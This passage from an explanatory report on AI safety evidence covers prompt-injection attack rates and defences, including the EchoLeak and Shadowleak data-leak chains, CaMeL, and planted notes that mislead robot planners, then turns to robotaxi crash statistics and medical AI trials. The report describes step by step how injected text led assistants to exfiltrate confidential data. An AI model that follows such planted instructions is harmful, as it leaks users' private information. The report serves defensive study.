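The study shows that these defences can be broken, but not how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power and let them see how confident some of the screening models were. A criminal might have neither. By the work-factor argument, a breakable defence can still be worth having if the system limits the number of attempts, and the researchers regard screening models as useful against unsophisticated attacks. But their results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is not a reliable measure of security, because the same defences that let through 1 or 2 percent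 of fixed attacks let through over 95 percent of adaptive ones.

### Success rates in recent system cards

Developers now publish some attack success rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. These rates mean little without the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives the following figures:

| Setting | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
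|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% |
| Restricted programming environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% |

If every attempt in the first row had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The actual rate was below 86 percent even after 200 attempts. Attacks must therefore have succeeded easily in some scenarios and failed every time in others, so the single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the risk from many attempts.

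Later models seem to resist attacks better. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, that the model had an attack success rate of 0.41 percent on programming tasks, against 2.09 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If these are rates per attempt, an attacker making 200 attempts on a scenario would still succeed 0.8 times on average against Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

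According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injection attacks and 99.99 percent of direct ones. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore worked.

Figures from different cards do not show a reliable trend, because the attacks change as well as the models. Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on programming in February and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 2.09 percent in June, but the June attacks may simply have been stronger. The security company PromptArmor says its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, shows that its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings, but they are consistent with *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which a new and determined attacker did far better than the attacks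 in the published tests.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider who sent an employee one email could obtain confidential information the next time that employee asked Copilot a relevant question, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

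*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how several parts of the product, each with a sensible purpose, combined to cause the leak.

| Part | Purpose | How it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds emails and files relevant to a question | Placed the outsider's email alongside confidential material |
| Injection detector | Blocks text that tries to give Copilot orders | Missed an email worded as a business request to a person |
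| Link filter | Removes outside links from Copilot's answers | Recognised one way of writing a link but not another |
| Image display | Loads pictures in an answer automatically | Requested a picture from a web address that contained the confidential text |
| List of approved sites | Blocks pictures from unknown sites | Included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other sites |

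Copilot could not send emails itself, but the attack only required it to write an answer containing a picture link. Ordinary software carried out the remaining steps. As with the products that Evtimov and colleagues examined, a more accurate model would not have fixed the flaws in the surrounding code.

The attack had to get past three safeguards: the detector, the link filter and the list of approved sites. If each one stopped 99 percent of attempts and the three worked independently, a random attempt would get past all of them once in a million times. But an attacker who could test them separately would need only about 100 attempts to get past each one, or 300 in total, and could then combine the results. Aim's researchers worked in a similar way, dealing with one safeguard after another.

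Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, the fix included removing that kind of link and embedded images from outside content. This blocks the route by which data left, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish instructions from data. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so the evidence comes from the researchers' demonstration.

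Similar flaws appeared before and after it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product that still required the victim to click on a link. It was found in February 2024 and fixed that July. In June 2025 researchers reported another, called Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A hidden instruction in an email could make the tool search the user's inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's employer might have seen no trace of it on the company's computers. Shadowleak was fixed by early August.

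### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

One way to defend an agent is to train the model to resist planted instructions. The agent can still do everything it could before, and the system cards suggest that the training works to some extent. But it does not guarantee that an attack will fail. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", points out that stopping 95 percent of attacks would be a failing grade in web security.

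Engineers can instead design the system so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions, whether or not it fools the model. AgentDojo's tool filter is a crude version of this. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, goes much further by separating control (which actions to take) from data (the values those actions use). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts, a privileged model, a quarantined model and an interpreter. They would handle Ana's request like this:

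1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees Ana's request but never the web page. It writes a short program that reads the page, extracts the date of the meeting and creates one calendar event on that date.
2. **Read.** The quarantined model reads the page and returns a date. It has no tools, so even if the planted line fools it, it can't create an event.
3. **Check.** The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action it applies security rules. For example, a rule could forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a web page. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter can block it or ask the user, as TechSpot explains.

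The cactus event never appears because the program contains only one event, but the page can still supply a false date. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted this limitation of such designs, giving the example of a hotel listing that gets the model to recommend that hotel. In a factory, a plan that copies a temperature limit from a manual into a controller would also copy a false limit, unless a rule restricted the allowed values.

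The main drawback of these defences is that agents complete fewer tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The figures are rounded percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 48 | 31 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63 | 48 | 15 |
| Spotlighting | 60 | 45 | 35 |
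| CaMeL | 30 | 33 | 0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there were no attacks, the agent with CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The gap was smaller under attack, because attacks also disrupted the undefended agent's work.

These figures may overstate how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *AgentSys* promotes a rival defence, and a small model may be especially bad at writing a whole plan in advance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. An ordinary agent can work out the format of a tool's output by looking at it, but CaMeL's planner has to know the format before it sees any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, found that CaMeL needed full descriptions of these formats to be reasonably useful. Developers have to write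 the descriptions only once for each set of tools.

CaMeL also needs more computation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an agent operating a computer on 17 tasks read about 1.6 times as much text with CaMeL as without it, and wrote about 35 times as much. The agent with CaMeL had five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the increase.

Sometimes a user wants an agent's actions to depend on the text it reads. If Ana asks her assistant to do whatever her landlord's email requests, nobody can plan the assistant's actions before reading the email. Better documentation and lower computing costs will not solve this more basic problem. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks like Ana's.

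The guarantee also depends on the interpreter and its rules being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, a language with features that make it hard to prove where information can flow. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not include CaMeL among its twelve defences, although five of its authors had helped to create it. An attack by outsiders with the same resources would be a useful test.

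For safety-critical work, the design approach looks more promising than training alone. Engineers can state a rule such as "outside text never selects an action" and check the interpreter against it. They can't check a model's general tendency to resist attacks in the same way. The loss of flexibility also matters less for a machine that performs a few known tasks than for an office assistant.

### Written notices that robots obey

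Some experimental robots use a multimodal model to decide what to do next. Such a model can read words in a camera image, so an attacker can write instructions on a piece of paper and place it in the camera's view. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) examines this attack on robot arms. The attacker needs access to the robot's surroundings but not to its software or network. The threat model is the same as for stickers on a stop sign, except that the attacker doesn't have to design a pattern to exploit a particular detector's weaknesses.

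*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o and found that the model could both ignore relevant text and act on irrelevant text. In one test, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box. The model ordered the move despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was wet and that nobody should touch it. In the other test, the model refused a legitimate request because it treated the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork as a warning. With an added component that judges whether text is relevant to the task, the arm responded correctly in both cases. The two demonstrations show that these errors happen but don't measure how often.

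A robot that ignored all written text would be safe from planted notes but would also ignore warnings such as "wet paint" and "high voltage". CaMeL's separation is hard to apply here, as with the landlord's email, because a genuine warning should change the plan. A partial solution is to let text make the robot more cautious but never less cautious. The artwork could still stop the arm, but no note could make the robot take a dangerous action it would not otherwise have taken. This is safe only where stopping is harmless, which is not the case for a car on a motorway.

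*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studied printed notices as a way to attack groups of robots, but inserted the words directly into the model's input instead of having a camera read them. The paper describes its success rates as an upper bound, since a real camera would misread some notices. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) lists harming people, destroying objects and self-destruction among the possible results of such attacks. Whether a model's bad decision leads to any of these depends on the rest of the robot. For example, a separate controller that limits a robot arm's speed and force would still apply those limits after a notice had misled the model.

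None of these experiments measured how often an attack would injure someone in a deployed safety-critical system. AgentDojo simulates office work, and EchoLeak exposed documents, which is not harm as ISO and IEC define it. The robot studies come closer, but a laboratory test with a toy rabbit reveals little about a car, which moves too fast to wait for clarification and has to obey some of the signs that strangers put in front of it.

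## Crash statistics from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have now covered hundreds of millions of miles in American cities, so crash records can show how often they hurt people in ordinary driving, which laboratory tests and attack experiments cannot. Researchers count a fleet's crashes per mile driven without a human driver and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in the same places, though counting the human crashes fairly is the hardest part.

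### Making the two counts comparable

The comparison needs four numbers:

relative crash rate = (driverless crashes ÷ driverless miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Crash rates for driverless fleets and human drivers must be measured in the same unit, either crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, when police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that drove exactly as well as the average human would look 1.7 times as dangerous.

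Companies with driverless cars also report far more of their crashes than human drivers do. Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required them to file crash reports, and until June 2025 these covered any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers in California and Texas normally have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, and many don't report it even then. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police.

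Researchers can correct for unreported human crashes by raising the human count. If 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain the other 68 percent, so dividing the police count by 0.68 gives the full number. Waymo does this for injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, instead removed from the driverless count any crash that a human driver would not have reported.

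Driverless cars and human drivers also use different mixes of roads. Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on freeways for most of this period, so both groups of researchers removed freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human figures. Waymo also gives more weight to human crash rates in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are usually higher in dense areas.

### Waymo's own figures

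Waymo's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's rate was lower than the human benchmark, by a statistically significant margin, for crashes with any reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than in the human benchmark.

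Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and differences the company publishes. The intervals come from a standard (Poisson) calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
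| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals account only for chance, and a poor benchmark could shift the results by more. For example, without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figure is also an 82 percent reduction and uses no such correction, so Waymo looks safer even without it.

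The serious-injury figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and counts crashes without a report by the time of publication as "unknown". If three of those unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for them because it has not driven enough miles to make one statistically meaningful.

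### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026 IIHS published *Rise of the machines*, an analysis by its staff members Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They started with the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024, which cover every driverless-car company, and narrowed them down.

1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving. Two more had no usable description. This left 736.
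3. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22 percent.
4. They kept the crashes of driverless Waymo cars, because only Waymo published its mileage. There were 64, in about 50 million miles.

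Waymo cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes.

The results varied widely by city. The intervals for individual cities in this table are again Poisson calculations from the published counts.

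| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% lower | 66–84% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% lower | 4–58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% lower | 37–89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

The Austin figure in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) means very little because the numbers are so small. Waymo had two crashes, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own count its injury crash rate there is 84 percent below the human rate.

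In San Francisco, the small difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate may be due to the human data. Injury crashes make up 53 percent of the human crashes in that area's police records, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix. This is partly because Arizona has a lower reporting threshold, at $300. But minor crashes may also be less likely to enter police records around San Francisco, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Waymo's injury crash rate in the area was 76 percent lower than the human rate.

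Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. IIHS puts the human rate at 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher because it includes unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, while IIHS averaged over a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city is 0.67, which is still 47 percent below the IIHS benchmark even though Waymo's count includes injuries too minor for a police report. Waymo's rate is therefore lower than either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends on which one is used.

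### How much rests on judgement

In the third and most important step of the IIHS study, the researchers excluded 308 of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in the sample because they judged them too minor. Before this step, Waymo's rate was 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. Waymo would be no safer than human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly excluded at least 139 of the 308 crashes, or 45 percent.

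An error that large is unlikely. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and counting every "maybe" as a "yes" raised Waymo's rate. If they had counted only the definite cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent below the human rate.

The reports also record whether the police were involved, which gives a rough check on the researchers' judgement. Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes that the researchers coded "no", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 68 percent of those coded "yes". If those shares hold for driverless Waymo cars, police were involved in about 83 of their crashes. Using that number instead of the researchers' judgement would put Waymo's crash rate 59 percent below that of human drivers.

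The companies write the descriptions, which is a harder problem. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the federal reports and compared the results with the reports' coded fields. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model, relying on the company's account, classified only 7 of them that way. Human readers may resist a company's framing better than a model does, but they cannot recover a fact that the description omits. IIHS did use the coded field for airbags, so its identification of those crashes did not depend on the wording.

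### Empty cars, slow streets and average drivers

Driverless taxis often have nobody inside, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Jang estimated this effect using crashes from several companies that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 66 percent of such crashes among human drivers, 28 percent among driverless cars, and 44 percent among driverless cars with people inside. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. The estimate is uncertain because the occupied group contains only 80 crashes, and trips with passengers may follow different routes from empty ones.

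Waymo answers that its count includes injuries to anyone involved, such as pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. Empty cars probably exaggerate the fall in injury crashes somewhat, but they can't explain the fall in airbag crashes.

Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit of robotaxis. A robotaxi must first travel to its passenger, so if it drives two miles for every mile a person would have driven, the injury rate falls less per journey than per mile. At Waymo's current injury rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace to cancel the benefit. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds a little risk on the road, however well the car drives.

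Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Some of Waymo's advantage may therefore come from driving on slower streets, but researchers can't work out how much because nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, 41 percent against 27 percent for humans. This doesn't show that its cars drive badly at night, because they may do more of their driving then.

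Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes on the Idea That Robotaxis Are Safer* objects that about a quarter of human driving takes place on freeways, where Waymo gained approval to operate around three of its cities only in November 2025. The lack of freeway driving does not bias the results of either study, because both also removed freeways from the human figures, but it means that they offer no evidence about safety on freeways.

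The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as Teoh and colleagues point out. A driverless car that beats this average would reduce crashes if it replaced typical drivers, but it may still drive worse than an alert person could. Waymo says the crash rate for alert, sober drivers is difficult to calculate because figures for how many miles people drive in that state are not readily available. It is easier to compare driverless cars with newer human-driven cars. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars people drive explains little of the difference.

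### Cummings' criticism

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, studied Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars in California. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, Cummings found that the cars braked for no reason ("phantom braking") and coped poorly with human driving behaviour, which led to a relatively high number of crashes. The study's two benchmarks were 2.24 non-fatal crashes per million miles for human drivers on roads other than interstates, and nearly 14 for drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft.

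These benchmarks differ by a factor of six, so the choice between them can determine whether driverless cars appear to crash more or less often than human drivers. Waymo's unscreened rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles is more than three times the first benchmark and about half the second. A rate as high as 14 probably includes many minor bumps, which would make it the better comparison for unscreened driverless reports.

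Phantom braking, in which a car brakes unnecessarily, should cause other cars to hit Waymo's from behind more often. IIHS found 13 such crashes between two vehicles, a rate 40 percent below that of human drivers, though the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. In Waymo's latest figures, its rate of rear-end injury crashes is 48 percent below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes at intersections is 96 percent below. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Unnecessary braking may cause some of them, but not enough to outweigh the system's safety benefits.

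Cummings also argues that driverless cars may replace human driving errors with "human coding errors", a phrase quoted in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. A crash rate includes crashes that such errors have already caused, but not those that could result from an error in the next software update, which would reach the whole fleet. Waymo's totals combine every software version since the service began.

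Other critics object that Waymo's employees co-wrote much of the research that the company promotes. Waymo told Gizmodo that the papers were peer-reviewed and that researchers can obtain the raw data. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, saw nothing obvious missing from those data but agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis. The IIHS study largely answers this objection, but it is not fully independent. It relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its three authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff.

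### Other companies

Waymo's crash record doesn't represent the whole industry. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, using mileage that companies had reported to California regulators. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers', while the rate for Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that also ran driverless taxis there and has since closed, was significantly higher.

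Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. In April, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for every location. Without mileage, researchers can't calculate how often driverless cars crash, but they can compare the kinds of crash. Every rear-end collision between two cars has a striking car and a struck car, so human drivers as a group fill the two roles equally often. Jang found that driverless cars were the striking vehicle 0.12 times as often as the struck one. With the largest operator left out, the ratio was 0.14, although the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars also seem to run into the vehicle ahead less often than they are hit from behind.

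Tesla publishes its own figures but does not submit them to independent scrutiny, according to Electrek. Its cars had driven about 380,000 miles without a driver by late July 2026, as reported by the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). Human drivers in the IIHS study would have had about 1.5 crashes over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 21 percent chance of having no crashes, so even a crash-free record would have been weak evidence that Tesla's cars were safer.

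The American reporting rules do not cover the driverless taxis that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities. Judging the safety of those fleets would require their crash and mileage records and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets.

### What the record measures

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars, on the city streets where they have operated, crash and injure people much less often than human drivers do. On the scale that safety engineers use, the record looks more modest. At an average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁶ for human drivers. The car is nowhere near one failure in a billion hours, but neither is anyone else on the road. (These are crashes from any cause, including other people's driving, so they are not failure rates in the sense of IEC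 61508.)

Waymo's crash rate reflects the whole system, which combines learned components with detailed maps, cameras, lasers, radar, a separate check on each planned path, and remote staff the car can contact about a confusing scene. Crash counts do not show how often the object detector failed and another part compensated. A company that bought the same detector but left out the lasers or the remote staff could not claim the same crash rate.

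Nor do these figures measure resistance to attack, because a crash record reflects only the attacks that the cars have actually met.

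## Trials and hospital monitoring of medical models

Researchers studying driverless taxis have to build their own benchmark for human drivers, and in San Francisco two of these benchmarks differ by a factor of five. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning patients to care with or without a model. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance must come from the care.

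Such a trial also tests the model and the clinicians together, unlike laboratory tests on stored images. A doctor may catch a model's mistake, accept it, or dismiss a correct warning, and each response changes what happens to the patient.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

*Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence*, or MASAI, is a Lund University trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary screening or to screening with Transpara, a commercial model.

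In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describe what changed in the other group:

1. The model gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
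3. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

A radiologist therefore looked at every scan, whatever its score. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with Lund University's later count of interval cancers, those that appear after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

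| Result | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the model found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms. The size of the trial mattered because the increase in detection had narrowly missed statistical significance after the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

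The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because these are cancers that screening missed and they tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported that the rate was 12 percent lower with the model. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial did not show that the model reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to call the model no worse than ordinary reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the result narrowly met that standard.

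With the model, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Two random groups of this size should have nearly the same number of cancers, so about 65 of the extra ones, apart from any due to chance, would otherwise have been found after those two years or not at all. Finding a cancer early can save a life if the cancer is dangerous, but it leads to unnecessary treatment if the cancer would never have caused symptoms. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, which is encouraging, but 23 of the 76 were "in situ", meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

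This also affects the reported sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. It rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, but the calculation is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Extra detections raise this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same, so that number is better evidence of what screening missed.

### How few devices have had such a trial

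Trials like MASAI are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and in 28 of these the main measure was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

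The count is probably too low. The researchers found trials through the registration numbers in the FDA's summary of each device, so they could miss trials that a university or health service ran without the maker. But even if the true number were ten times higher, most devices would still have no trial on patient outcomes.

Only 12 of the 34 trials had posted results, and 12 had led to a peer-reviewed publication. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that negative or inconclusive findings are seldom published. If so, published trials make medical models look better than they are, and MASAI's success is weak evidence about the typical device.

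### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version, which hundreds of hospitals were using at the time, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

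Epic's sepsis model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent), although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC, a measure of how well its scores separate patients with sepsis from the rest, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of the gap came from how each side dated the start of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by relying on a doctor's existing suspicion of infection.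 The kidney model that used the timing of blood tests had the same weakness.

The model performed especially poorly for patients it could have helped. It identified 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases.

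| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first everywhere. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. When the second version correctly predicted sepsis, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it.

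The differences between hospitals matter as much as the improvement. Michigan has to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60 percent of its cases, so it would catch well under 60 percent with Emory's threshold of 37. A higher AUC doesn't guarantee more useful alerts. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer among its patients, at 1.8 percent of visits compared with 6.4 percent in Oregon.

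The last column shows a limit set by the hospital's routine. Scores from the first hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, nearly a third of sepsis patients fell into this group, and faster laboratory results might help them more than a better model would.

The test was also partly circular, because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. This would make the model look more accurate than it is. The effect was probably small, since the number of sepsis cases did not change at any site after the new version arrived. The study did not test whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

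### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's model for diabetic eye disease had the opposite problem. It was a good model used in a setting that did not suit it. Thailand has too few retina specialists to examine everyone with diabetes, so nurses photograph patients' eyes and specialists review the pictures, which can take weeks. The model was meant to give a result during the visit.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The model rejected eye photographs below a set quality, which was a sensible way to avoid guessing from blurred pictures. But the clinics did not always have the darkened rooms needed for good photographs, so the model rejected some of their pictures, and slow internet connections delayed results for others. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put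 people at the center* presents the fieldwork as a way to learn how an algorithm might help with diagnosis or unintentionally hinder it.

A simple calculation shows why accuracy alone could not predict the benefit:

patients who get a correct answer that day = share of photographs accepted × share of visits with a working connection × accuracy on accepted photographs

Suppose the model is right 95 percent of the time, rejects the photographs of one patient in five, and cannot be reached on one visit in ten. Then only 68 percent of patients leave with a correct answer. Perfect accuracy would raise this to 72 percent, while halving the rejections with better lighting would raise it to 77 percent.

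Rejecting a photograph is safer than giving a wrong "all clear", but somebody then has to retake the picture or send the patient to a specialist, and a patient who can't afford the journey may go without an examination. Lowering the quality threshold would reduce these trips, but the model would then process more pictures of the kind it classifies less accurately.

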